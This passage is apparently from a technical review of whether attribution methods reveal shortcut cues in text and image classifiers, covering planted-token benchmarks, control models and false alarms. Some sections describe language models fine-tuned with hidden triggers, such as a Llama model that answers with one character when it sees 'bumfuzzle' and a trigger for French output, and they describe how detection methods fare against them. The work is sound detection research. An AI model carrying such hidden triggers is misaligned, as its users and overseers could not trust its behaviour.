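P@k = (1/|D|) Σ_i |top_k(i) ∩ G_i| / k

Here D is the set of test texts, G_i the planted tokens in text i, and top_k(i) the k tokens with the highest scores. Mean rank measures how far down the ranking a reader has to go to find all the planted tokens:

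R = (1/|D|) Σ_i min{r : top_r(i) contains all of G_i}

A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 for single tokens or 2 for pairs.

Suppose the classifier relies on "sorry" and "hear" together, and a method ranks the tokens of a reply as "sorry", "frightening", "job", "hear". Precision at 2 is 0.5, because one of the top two tokens belongs to the phrase. The rank is 4, because a reader has to go through four tokens to find both words. If "hear" had come 40th, the rank would be 40, but precision would still be 0.5. So with a precision of 0.5, a reader may see "sorry" in every text and never notice the phrase.

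### Results for BERT

The table gives the range of precision over the three datasets.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
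| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.70–0.99 | 0.50–0.64 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples, unknown-word token | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The L2 norm of the gradient, one of the simplest methods, did best in almost every case, and the L1 norm did equally well. This is surprising given the saturation problem, but the planted tokens rank highest as long as their gradients are larger than those of the other words.

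LIME found nearly all the single tokens but often missed one token of a pair. On whole film reviews with the token-in-context shortcut, its precision was 0.77 and its mean rank was 97, compared with a mean rank of 2 for the L2 norm. A reader using LIME would usually see one of the two tokens near the top, but would often have to search much of the review for the other.

LIME's settings also affected its precision. Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision on single tokens in the toxicity data from 0.67 to 0.98, while a further increase to 3,000 added little. On SST2, its precision for the token in context was 0.88 when removed words were replaced with the unknown-word token, 0.62 when they were replaced with [MASK], and 0.63 when they were deleted. Bastings and colleagues suspect this is because fine-tuning includes the unknown-word token but never [MASK].

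For integrated gradients, the number of steps hardly mattered, but the choice between logits and probabilities did. On single tokens in the toxicity data, with a [MASK] baseline and 1,000 steps, precision was 0.70 for logits and 0.28 for probabilities.

### Large scores with the wrong sign

The weak methods probably gave the planted token one of the scores largest in magnitude in almost every text, but often with the wrong sign. On SST2, for example, the gradient mean (computed from logits) ranked the single planted token first in 41% of the texts, yet the token's mean rank was 12. In 20-token sentences, the mean rank would be about the same if the token came last in all the other texts (0.41 · 1 + 0.59 · 20 ≈ 12).

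BERT's design offers a likely explanation, although Bastings and colleagues do not discuss it. Before the first layer, standard versions of BERT normalise each token's embedding by subtracting the average of its 768 numbers and dividing by their standard deviation. Adding the same amount to all 768 numbers therefore doesn't change the result, so the mean of the gradient must be 0. Neither does multiplying them all by the same positive constant, so gradient times input must also be 0. If the software computes gradients before the normalisation, both scores are only rounding errors. These errors tend to be larger for tokens with larger gradients, but their sign is arbitrary. The L1 and L2 norms ignore signs, so they avoid the problem.

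This would also explain why integrated gradients with a zero baseline had exactly the same precision as gradient times input on all nine tasks, whether the researchers used 100 steps or 1,000, and logits or probabilities. Scaling every embedding towards zero doesn't change the normalised vectors, so the logit stays the same along the path except at zero itself, and the extra steps add no information.

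By contrast, the zero baseline did slightly better than the mask baseline in the earlier comparison on RoBERTa. RoBERTa normalises its embeddings in the same way, so the disagreement may come from whether the software sets the baseline before or after that step. Sarpong and Commey recommend that studies report the assumptions behind their attribution scores, including the baseline. For transformers, the description "a zero baseline" is too vague unless it specifies where in the network the zeros go.

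### Other models and longer cues

When Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one token at a time, the ranking of the methods reversed. Gradient times input had a precision of 1.00 on single tokens in all three datasets, while the L2 norm had 0.37 on the toxicity data. On two-token shortcuts, the L2 norm's precision never exceeded 0.56. They suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because each layer adds its output to the vector it received, but they did not test this.

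Success with one token did not carry over to two. On LSTMs, gradient times input fell from 1.00 for single tokens in whole film reviews to 0.35 for the token in context, with a mean rank of 212. On BERT, LIME fell from 1.00 to 0.59 on the toxicity data. A developer who tested these methods only by planting one odd word would conclude that they work and might then miss a phrase the model relies on.

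The protocol is therefore more useful as a way to choose a method than as a general ranking of methods. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on a certain kind of phrase can plant a similar one in their own data, retrain the classifier, see which method finds it, and then apply that method to the real classifier. The extra training takes little compute for a small fine-tuned model.

### Looking in the training data as well

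An attribution method can only highlight words in the text it is given, but the model learned the shortcut from its training data. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed using both the text and the training data. For a given prediction, their method scores every training example, either by estimating how much giving it more weight in training would change the prediction or by measuring its similarity to the text. It keeps the examples with the top and bottom 10% of scores. The simpler version then uses a gradient method to find the highest-scoring token in each of these examples, and lists the most frequent tokens. The other version trains a word-counting classifier to tell the top examples from the bottom ones, and lists the words with the largest weights.

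To test this, they added "dragon" to positive film-review sentences and "lizard" to negative ones in 30% of an SST2 training set. They then checked how often each method's top token was one of the two words.

| Method | Planted word on top |
|---|---|
| Gradient | 12.1% |
| Integrated gradients | 13.5% |
| Influence and gradient | 50.6% |
| Influence and integrated gradients | 30.1% |
| Influence and word-counting classifier | 67.0% |
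| Similarity and gradient | 48.7% |
| Similarity and integrated gradients | 46.8% |
| Similarity and word-counting classifier | 99.0% |

The first two figures are far below the 0.99 that Bastings and colleagues got from gradients on BERT. Bastings and colleagues attribute the gap to Pezeshkpour and colleagues' use of the mean to turn gradients into token scores. That can only be part of the reason, since Bastings and colleagues themselves got 0.41 and 0.43 with the gradient mean on single tokens in SST2, about three times as high as the first two figures.

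The data may account for some of the rest. Pezeshkpour and colleagues chose the planted word to match the sentence's real sentiment, so a model could classify these sentences correctly from the ordinary words and give "dragon" little weight. They do not report checking whether the model relied on the planted words in this experiment, so a low score could mean that the attribution method failed or that the score was accurate and the model relied on the word only weakly.

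The 99% is also weaker evidence for attribution than it looks, because that version uses no token scores from the model, only word counts in the most and least similar training examples. It could list a word that is common in the similar examples even if the model ignored it. The list still gives a developer candidates to test, but the developer has to confirm separately that the model relies on them.

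Pezeshkpour and colleagues did confirm that the model relied on the phrase in a second experiment, which used real ratings such as "8/10" in 100 IMDB reviews. Removing the rating changed the predicted label in 9% of the reviews, and replacing it with 10 minus the rating changed it in 34%. A number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens in 64% of cases for gradients, 78% for integrated gradients, and between 48% and 99% for the combined methods, so adding the training data did not always help. The comparison also favours the combined methods, because they pool words from about 1,000 training reviews while the ordinary methods use only one review at a time.

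Looking at training examples has a clearer advantage for cues that are not words. Some inference models label a pair of sentences as "follows" because the two share many words. In the test pairs for this shortcut, every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first, so highlighting words in them can't show that the overlap matters. In influential training pairs, where only some words overlap, the combined methods ranked an overlapping word highest in 38% to 81% of cases, compared with 17% for random choice.

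### How realistic are planted shortcuts?

Each result from Bastings and colleagues comes from one training run, and another run could give a somewhat different number. The gap between 0.99 and 0.41 is too consistent across datasets to be due to chance, but a difference of a few hundredths may be.

A bigger concern is that the tokens are artificial. A token like #0 has no meaning before fine-tuning, so the model learns it only through the shortcut. "Sorry" already has a meaning from BERT's earlier training, and it occurs in both empathic and empty replies. The model may therefore use it in several ways, and the scores will combine those uses.

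The planted rules also have no exceptions and apply to a sixth of the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues criticise earlier planted tests as extreme for similar reasons. Their own test used much rarer actor names but did not include gradient norms, so it is unknown whether the best method for #0 would also be best for a rare name.

High precision also does not rule out false alarms. Bastings and colleagues report scores for the planted tokens only in models that rely on them, so a method that always highlighted unusual tokens would do well on their test.

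In *GECOBench*, Wilming, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used ordinary words instead. They took 1,610 sentences from Wikipedia's plot summaries of well-known books and wrote a male, a female and a non-binary version of each, changing only words like "she" and "her". They then trained BERT to tell the versions apart and checked how much of the attribution went to the changed words. To succeed, a model must use at least some of these words, but not necessarily all of them.

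The attribution scores matched the changed words better when the researchers fine-tuned more of BERT's layers, especially the embeddings, even though the models were about equally accurate. They take this to suggest that associations from BERT's earlier training distort the explanations. But the models may also have differed in which of the changed words they used, in which case some of the scores counted as errors would have been faithful. Either way, a method that works on one BERT classifier may do worse on another trained differently for the same task.

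### Larger and newer models

No one seems to have fully repeated the protocol on a larger transformer classifier. The closest recent test uses a chat model with a planted trigger. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to answer with a single Chinese character whenever a prompt contained the rare word "bumfuzzle", and to respond normally otherwise. They also trained a second version more aggressively, which cut its accuracy on school maths problems from about 50% to 8%. Both versions reacted to the trigger every time in their tests.

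The measure here is, roughly, the trigger's share of the positive attribution scores in a prompt.

| Method | First version | Aggressively trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one token at a time | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley values (sampled) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

The methods rank in the same order in both columns, with integrated gradients last, as it was with planted actor names. Lee and colleagues attribute its low rank to unrealistic points on the straight path from the baseline to the input. Leave-one-out has an easy task here because no other cue can replace the trigger, as one could in the toy g.

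The first column is more worrying because the trigger decided the response, yet no method gave it more than 8% of the credit on average. A token with a low share can still rank high, because the remaining credit in a long prompt can be spread over many tokens. But anyone who measured reliance by the size of the scores would have badly underestimated it. The experiment did not include gradient norms, so it neither supports nor contradicts the best result from BERT.

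A large model can also pick up shortcuts from the examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners* (2023) masked each word of the example texts in turn and measured the change in the model's performance to find such cues, which is leave-one-out applied to the prompt. The model also put considerable attention weight on planted words such as "water", but attention weights are weak evidence on their own.

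The evidence on gradients in larger models is mixed. *ICE* (2026) compares attribution scores with random ones. For Llama 3.1, gradient scores beat random ones 97.2% of the time on a dataset of inference pairs, but only 46.0% of the time on SST2. For the much smaller GPT-2, they did so 14.8% of the time on French text. These tests don't use a planted shortcut, so they can't show whether the gradients missed a cue that the model used. They suggest that the near-perfect results of gradient norms on BERT may not hold for other models, or even for one larger model across datasets.

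## Unsuspected cues and false alarms

A researcher who suspects a phrase can search for it, pick a few dozen replies that contain it and check the phrase's scores. Without a suspected phrase, the researcher has to read the scores for a sample of replies, most of which won't contain a rare cue. In ActorCorr, for example, each planted actor's name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, so a random sample of 50 reviews has only a 14% chance of containing a given name.

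False alarms are probably the bigger obstacle. In every text, an attribution method scores some word highest, whether or not the model has a shortcut. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 recurring phrases and the classifier relies on 20 of them. A method that highlights 90% of the phrases the classifier relies on and 20% of the others would highlight 18 real cues and 196 false ones, so only about 8% of the highlighted phrases would be real cues.

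The planted-shortcut tests on BERT estimated how often a method flags a cue the model relies on (the 90%), but not how often it flags a cue the model doesn't rely on (the 20%). Measuring the second rate requires a control model that has the same design but does not rely on the cue. A high score for "sorry" is evidence of reliance only if the word would score lower in a control model.

### Testing explanations against control models

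Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, made this comparison for image classifiers, using hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted a cue (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in training images of only one class. To check whether a model relied on the cue, they added it to images that the model had put in another class and counted how often the prediction switched to the cue's class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if its predictions switched more than 85% of the time, and used models that switched less than 10% of the time, for every cue and class, as controls.

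They tested three kinds of explanation:

- Feature attribution: plain gradients, integrated gradients, and two variants of the gradient called SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation.
- Concept activation: a method called TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with example images.
- Training point ranking: influence functions, which list the training images that most affected a prediction.

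To evaluate attribution, they compared each map of scores with an ideal map that puts all the importance on the cue. The similarity measure is near 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They read 0.2–0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5–0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. These are the results for images with the hospital tag.

| Task | Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
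|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age | Control | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knee | Relies on tag | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knee | Control | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Control | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The control models' maps put much of the importance on the tag, even though those models ignore it. The methods therefore seem to work reasonably well only if one looks just at the rows for models that rely on the tag. On the dog photographs, the control model's gradient map was even closer to the ideal shortcut map than that of the model that relies on the tag. With the blurred background, every attribution method performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

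Adebayo and colleagues simulated an unknown cue by using images without it and comparing the maps from the two kinds of model. They conclude that attribution would not alert a user to the tag or the stripes. Their results for the tag support this less clearly than they suggest, because the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42 except for guided backpropagation. That is weak on their own scale, so the maps did differ. But a real user has one model and nothing to compare it with, and the maps from two control models might differ just as much.

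Their user study is better evidence. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a planted cue and participants saw only its predictions, the median answer was 4. Each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it to 3 among participants who had not been warned about such cues. Among those who had been warned, the median was 3 with SmoothGrad or influence functions and 2 with TCAV, so only warned participants with TCAV rejected the model. Unwarned participants with influence functions also gave the sound model a 3, so some of their caution had nothing to do with the cue.

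TCAV also produced fewer false alarms than attribution in the quantitative tests, but it can only test concepts that the user has already thought of, so it can't find new ones. For attribution, Adebayo and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that contain the suspected cue and computing scores for the class associated with it. To check "I'm sorry to hear that", a user would compute attribution scores for the "empathic" logit on replies that contain the phrase.

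### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain the evidence even if people can't see it. They also criticised the similarity measure because a high value can be meaningless. In a toy task, random heatmaps scored 0.965 for detecting a known cue, barely below the 1.000 of ideal heatmaps.

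The Explainer Divergence Score replaces the human judge with a trained network. For each planted cue, 100 image classifiers were trained with the shortcut and 100 without it. Another network was then trained on explanations from 70 classifiers of each kind to predict whether an explanation came from a shortcut model. The score is this network's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 classifiers, where guessing would give 0.5.

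The images showed simple shapes, and the cues were a small square, a stripe and noise over the whole image. Integrated gradients had accuracies of 0.80, 0.83 and 0.72 for the three cues on one dataset, and at least 0.987 for all three on the other. Accuracy stayed that high even on images without the cue, from a class unrelated to it. Cardozo and colleagues saw no obvious sign of a shortcut in those heatmaps.

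This is good evidence that a shortcut can change a model's attribution scores in places where nobody would look. But it is not yet a way to find an unknown cue, because the detector learned from 70 models known to have exactly that shortcut, and anyone who could build those models would already know what to test for. It would be more useful to know whether a detector trained on one cue would recognise another, which can't be determined from the scores for separate cues.

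Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, avoid the need for models with a known shortcut by looking for predictions that are unusual for the model itself. Their method, Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), is for classifiers that take both an image and a text. It first generates an edited image and an edited text that together change the predicted class. It then restores the original image, the original text or both, and measures the log-odds v of the original prediction:

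- image contribution = v(image) − v(neither)
- text contribution = v(text) − v(neither)
- interaction = v(both) − v(image) − v(text) + v(neither)

The last formula is the one used earlier for the interaction between two words. The three numbers form a profile of the prediction, which CMA compares with the profiles of a reference population, for example 200 training inputs. CMA flags the prediction for review if the 25th-nearest reference profile is unusually far away.

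In the text test, the model had to identify a handwritten digit shown with a short text record. In 2% of inputs, a line beginning with "Site:" revealed the correct digit. At a review threshold of 10%, CMA flagged 73.8% of the predictions that followed this planted line and none of the predictions on inputs without a shortcut. A threshold of 20% raised detection to 81.0% and false alarms to 4.4%.

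The sample was very small. The percentages match 31 and 34 flags in 42 runs, which would be 14 inputs with three random seeds each, and there were 15 inputs without a shortcut. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 18%, there would be a 5% chance of no false alarms in 15 inputs. Detection depended on the type of score as well as the comparison. With the same reference inputs, InterSHAP, which also separates out interactions, did about as well as CMA (AUROC 0.985 and 0.987 for image and text cues on the digit task), while KernelSHAP got only 0.774.

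A profile shows that the text dominated but not which words did, although CMA's edits then correctly located the "Site:" line. The method detects rare behaviour, which is a more serious limitation for stock phrases. The reference population contained only four examples of each shortcut. If a fifth of all replies contain "I'm sorry to hear that", reliance on it is normal for the model and the method may not flag it. Hasić and colleagues acknowledge that common shortcuts can remain undetected.

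### High importance for a meaningless watermark

*Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on false alarms, again from images. It starts from a well-known case in which layer-wise relevance propagation highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses. Many people took this as proof that attribution reveals shortcuts, but Clark and colleagues asked whether the method would have highlighted the watermark anyway.

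They trained convolutional networks to classify images of cats and dogs in three settings. In the first, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, balanced setting, half of each did, so the watermark did not help predict the class. In the third, no training image had one. The networks trained on the 80/20 data learned to use the watermark. Their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 on test images where the watermark was uninformative, while the AUROC of the networks from the balanced setting stayed at about 0.89 on every test set.

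Clark and colleagues then applied five attribution methods, including integrated gradients and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, to test images with and without the watermark. For each image, they divided the average importance of the watermark's area by the average importance of the whole image. In all three settings, this ratio was about 1 without the watermark and about 2 with it.

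Across the settings, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio (R²), depending on the method. Whether the network was trained on informative or balanced watermarks explained only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most importance in networks trained without watermarks.

The first of these figures is expected, since a model that relies on a watermark should give it more importance when it is present. The 2–3% figure is the damaging one because it compares networks that use the shortcut with networks that have no reason to. That difference was statistically clear but far too small to help someone looking at a single heatmap. It might be larger for a stronger shortcut, since this watermark pointed to the right class only 80% of the time.

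The methods' output depended mostly on the look of the image. A simple edge-detection filter, which has no access to the network, produced similar maps. When the researchers reversed the colour coding, so that high numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones, the networks classified equally well. But two of the methods now gave the watermark less importance than the rest of the image.

None of this was tested on text or on transformers. Words have no brightness, and the 2–3% figure should not be applied to BERT. A related problem could still occur, because gradient times input and integrated gradients with a zero baseline both multiply gradients by the values in a token's embedding. Tokens with larger values could therefore get larger scores for reasons unrelated to the label.

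The experiment also helps with choosing a control model. A classifier trained on data without the phrase "I'm sorry to hear that" might give it a high score just because the phrase is unfamiliar. A control trained on data in which the phrase is equally common in empathic and non-empathic replies would be a fairer comparison, but researchers can balance the data this way only once they suspect the phrase.

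### Words that help without predicting the label

Some features are useful to a model even though they have no statistical connection with the label. Statisticians call them suppressor variables. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, explain them with two features. The label z is either 1 or −1, η is noise unrelated to the label, and

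x₁ = z + η, x₂ = η

A model that uses only x₂ can do no better than guess, but one that computes x₁ − x₂ gets z exactly right because the noise cancels out. If z is 1 and η is 3, the features are 4 and 3, and gradient times input gives them scores of 4 and −3. So x₂ gets three quarters as much importance as x₁, even though x₂ by itself carries no information about the label.

A text classifier could have suppressors too. For example, an empathy classifier might react to emotional words, but a reply that quotes the other person's post will contain emotional words that its writer didn't choose. The words "you wrote" might be equally common in empathic and non-empathic replies, but a good model would use them to discount the quotation. Their attribution score would be negative, and someone auditing the model could easily mistake them for a shortcut.

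Wilming and colleagues worked out the scores that common methods give in a version of this problem with partly correlated noise, and most of the methods gave the suppressor some importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists gradients, integrated gradients, LIME, Shapley values and layer-wise relevance propagation among the methods affected. It proposes a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, which says that a feature should get a non-zero score only if it is statistically associated with the label. The paper argues that attribution methods without this property can't reliably diagnose models, because users will assume that a highlighted feature is informative.

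A high score for "you wrote" correctly shows that the model relies on those words, because deleting them changes the logit. The score is a false alarm if the user reads it as evidence of a shortcut, since the model would do worse without the information the words provide. A deletion test can't distinguish a shortcut from legitimate use of the words, because the logit changes in both cases.

Meeting the proposed requirement can introduce another kind of misleading score. The pattern approach, for example, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which gives suppressors a score of 0. In the two-feature example, η does not vary with z, so x₂ gets 0. But in the toy empathy classifier f, this approach would give "your" a positive score if the word usually accompanies a specific clause, even though f has no term for "your".

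Attribution scores are more informative alongside separate tests of whether each feature is associated with the label. Clark and colleagues note that combining a model with such tests can distinguish informative features that the model uses from informative features it ignores, and both from suppressors. A phrase with a high attribution score is a candidate shortcut if it is clearly associated with the label, and may be a suppressor if it has no association. The tests have to cover whole phrases, or they will miss cues like "redirect talk:" in the Wikipedia comments.

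### Evidence from text

The closest counterpart for text is GECOBench, where only the gendered words differ between the versions of a sentence. The other words have no association with the label, so by the requirement above their scores should be 0. Wilming and colleagues rated each method by the gendered words' share of the total attribution. If a sentence has two gendered words and they get 0.9 and 0 of the total, the result is 0.9. The measure therefore doesn't penalise a method for highlighting only one of several gendered words, but it does penalise giving importance to words that aren't gendered.

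In the harder version of the dataset, where only words referring to the subject of the sentence change, most methods gave less than 25% of the total attribution to the relevant words and the rest to words that could not help with the task. Integrated gradients did best on all the BERT models but had done poorly in several tests with planted cues, so a ranking of methods from one kind of test evidently doesn't carry over to another.

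Every method tested on BERT did worse than a baseline that scores each word by its covariance with the label and doesn't use the model at all. This is weaker evidence against the methods than it seems, because the benchmark defines the correct answer by association with the label, which is nearly the same as what the baseline computes. A faithful method would score below the baseline whenever BERT relied on words other than those the benchmark counts as correct.

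BERT may well have used other words. In one sentence labelled female, gradient times input highlighted "she" for a model with retrained embeddings, but gave "Bella" a rather high score for a model with fine-tuned embeddings and attention layers. BERT could have learned in its earlier training that Bella is a woman's name, in which case the highlight might be faithful. It could also be a false alarm, and replacing the name would help to tell whether it is.

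Wilming and colleagues also trained a small model with a single attention layer from scratch, so it had no associations from earlier training. Almost all the methods did much better on it, and gradient times input nearly matched the covariance baseline. This fits their view that BERT's earlier training is part of the problem. But the small model also has far fewer layers, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from simpler computation. It also lacks the kind of control used in the watermark study, because both models have to use gendered words to do the task.

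### From words to concepts

Attribution could also score concepts that the model represents internally, instead of individual words. If a classifier represents "formulaic condolence" as a single concept, one score for that concept could replace separate scores for "sorry", "hear" and "that". The score might also cover variants such as "so sorry about this".

The most common tool for finding such concepts is the sparse autoencoder. It is a small network trained on the vectors h from one layer of a model:

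z = σ(W_enc · h + b_enc), ĥ = W_dec · z + b_dec

Here σ is a nonlinear function. Training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close as possible to h while allowing only a few entries of z to be non-zero for any input. Each entry of z is called a feature, and researchers usually interpret it by reading the texts in which it is most active. They can then describe a model's vector as a combination of a few features that may have recognisable meanings.

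In *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) adapted this to text classifiers. They trained their ClassifSAE together with a small classifier that had to reproduce the original model's labels from a subset of the features, which concentrates the relevant information in that subset. They extracted 20 concepts for each of seven models, from BERT to an eight-billion-parameter Llama, on four tasks that included film reviews and offensive tweets.

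Replacing a model's internal vector with its reconstruction from these concepts left the predicted label unchanged in 96–98% of texts, averaged over the tasks. Switching off one concept changed the label in 10–18% of the texts where it was active. A competing method, HI-Concept, changed the label in up to 34%, but its concepts were active in 39–62% of texts and were harder to interpret.

Two design choices could make ClassifSAE miss stock phrases. It penalises features that are active in more than 10% of texts, so a phrase found in a fifth of all replies might be split over several features or blended with others. It also rates a concept as more interpretable when the texts that activate it are similar in meaning. Replies that begin with "I'm sorry to hear that" may be about a lost job, an illness or a dead pet, so a feature that detected the phrase perfectly could get a poor rating. Even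 a well-labelled concept does not show which words activated it, and Le Bail and colleagues note that few methods connect input words to concepts and concepts to the label.

Some evidence suggests that concept scores can track a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) trained image classifiers on data with a planted cue in 0% to 100% of the relevant images, in steps of 10%. The average importance of the real concepts fell as the models depended more on the cue, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.82 on two datasets. But this trend is visible only across a series of models, and it does not identify the cue that replaced the real concepts.

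### Do concept scores match what the model does?

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested concept scores on text. They used GPT-2 Small, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features from its seventh layer, and single sentences from film reviews. They trained simple classifiers (probes) to predict sentiment from the features, then used SHAP and other methods to score how much each feature contributed to the probes' predictions. To see what the features did in GPT-2 itself, they changed the features and measured the difference between the model's logits for "wonderful" and "awful" as the next word.

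One experiment used 100 pairs of sentences, edited so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. Each edit either added a clause with sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleted a sentence's only sentiment word. A good method should give higher scores to the features whose activity changed than to randomly chosen ones.

| Scores | AUROC, sentiment inserted | AUROC, sentiment word deleted |
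|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the individual sentence | 0.792 | 0.520 |
| Average SHAP over many sentences | 0.792 | 0.509 |
| Weights of the probe | 0.610 | 0.503 |

SHAP found inserted sentiment fairly well but was close to chance for deleted sentiment. The deletions did affect GPT-2's output, since the difference between its two logits moved in the expected direction in 77% of pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to notice.

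This result matters for stock phrases because a missing phrase can also be a cue. A classifier might label a thoughtful reply "not empathic" because it lacks "I'm sorry". Word-level attribution then has no token to highlight, and the result suggests that concept-level attribution may not help much.

The scores were also only weakly related to the effects of changing features directly. Across 116 features, the correlation between a feature's SHAP score and the size of its effect was 0.26 for one probe and 0.28 for the other. The scores had no reliable relationship with the direction of the effect. The attribution methods agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

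The study's design may explain part of the mismatch. SHAP explained the probe, but the intervention measured GPT-2's preference between two words, and the probe may use features that GPT-2 does not use for that choice. The study also covers only one small model and one layer. A fairer test would use a fine-tuned classifier, whose own output layer could replace the probe.

Two studies of other tasks found the same kind of false alarm. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined a language model with a planted trigger for French output. Some late-layer features scored highly because they helped produce French, but changing them did not control the trigger's effect. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied whether a model reports that researchers have altered its internal activity. Removing the 200 features that most strongly promoted the answer "Yes" had no measurable effect on the model's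 detection rate, while removing fewer than 200 of the features that pushed against "Yes" cut it from 39.5% to 10.1%.

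## Disagreement, instability and proven limits

Developers who don't know what a classifier relies on often run several attribution methods and look for agreement, but they usually find little. According to Sarpong and Commey, Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones).

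Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods compute different quantities. In the toy classifier g = 2·min(1, p + q), for example, two redundant stock phrases each get 0 from gradients and leave-one-out but 1 from Shapley values, and all three results are correct. Sarpong and Commey argue that it usually makes no sense to ask which of two methods is right, because the answer depends on which mathematical properties one wants the scores to have. Disagreement clearly indicates error only when two methods are supposed to compute the same quantity, as when both estimate the same Shapley values.

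### Preferences for certain words and positions

Methods also differ in the kinds of words they tend to highlight. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on natural language inference and compared the four highest-scoring tokens from each of six methods on 9,842 sentence pairs. For integrated gradients, gradient times input and a combination of the two, about 10% of these tokens were punctuation. Nearly every sentence in the data ends with a full stop, so punctuation can hardly predict the label.

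The methods also highlighted different words in the same phrase. In 1,963 two-word noun phrases such as "the ships", plain gradients highlighted the noun 99% of the time. In almost half of those cases, gradient times input highlighted "the".

The researchers therefore also counted two methods as agreeing if they highlighted any part of the same short phrase. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for words to 0.69 for phrases, on a scale from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap). Compared with the paper's random baselines of 0.54 and 0.57, the methods seem to agree more on phrases than on words, but those baselines assume four highlighted tokens per text, and the comparison allowed more. A stricter baseline in the same paper, which shuffles each method's own scores, averages 0.58 for words and 0.66 for phrases. The methods' actual agreement is about 0.03 higher in both cases.

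Gradient times input and integrated gradients often agreed with other methods no more than shuffled scores did. Like BERT, DistilBERT normalises its embeddings, so some of these scores may again have been rounding errors.

Comparing methods phrase by phrase is still reasonable in an audit, because one method may highlight "sorry" and another "that" in the same condolence. It is less useful when a single word reverses the meaning, as "not" does in "not lazy".

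Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, tested for such preferences using data with no useful cues. They generated random sequences of 20 tokens, for example only full stops and commas, and labelled them at random. They then fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a newer and somewhat larger model, with ten random seeds each. Both models performed at chance level. On such data, an unbiased attribution method should rank each position, and each type of token, highest about equally often.

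The study's three measures of bias all use the Jensen–Shannon distance JS, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Let P_s be the distribution of a method's top-ranked tokens for the model trained with seed s, P the same distribution pooled over all seeds, and U the uniform distribution.

- Bias-cons is the average of JS(P_s, P_t) over all pairs of seeds. It measures how much the pattern depends on the seed.
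- Bias-agg is JS(P, U), the distance from an even distribution.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between P and the pooled distributions of the other methods.

A method that always picked the first of 20 positions would have a Bias-agg of about 0.92. The averages over the six methods were much lower.

| Artificial texts | Position bias, BERT | Position bias, ModernBERT | Lexical bias, BERT | Lexical bias, ModernBERT |
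|---|---|---|---|---|
| "table", "the" and full stops | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Full stops and commas | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Shuffled punctuation marks | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.29 |

BERT tends to have more position bias and ModernBERT more lexical bias, which Kamp and colleagues describe as a trade-off. Two models are too few to establish a trade-off, and these two also differ in size, training data and how they represent positions. The comparison doesn't show that reducing one bias increases the other.

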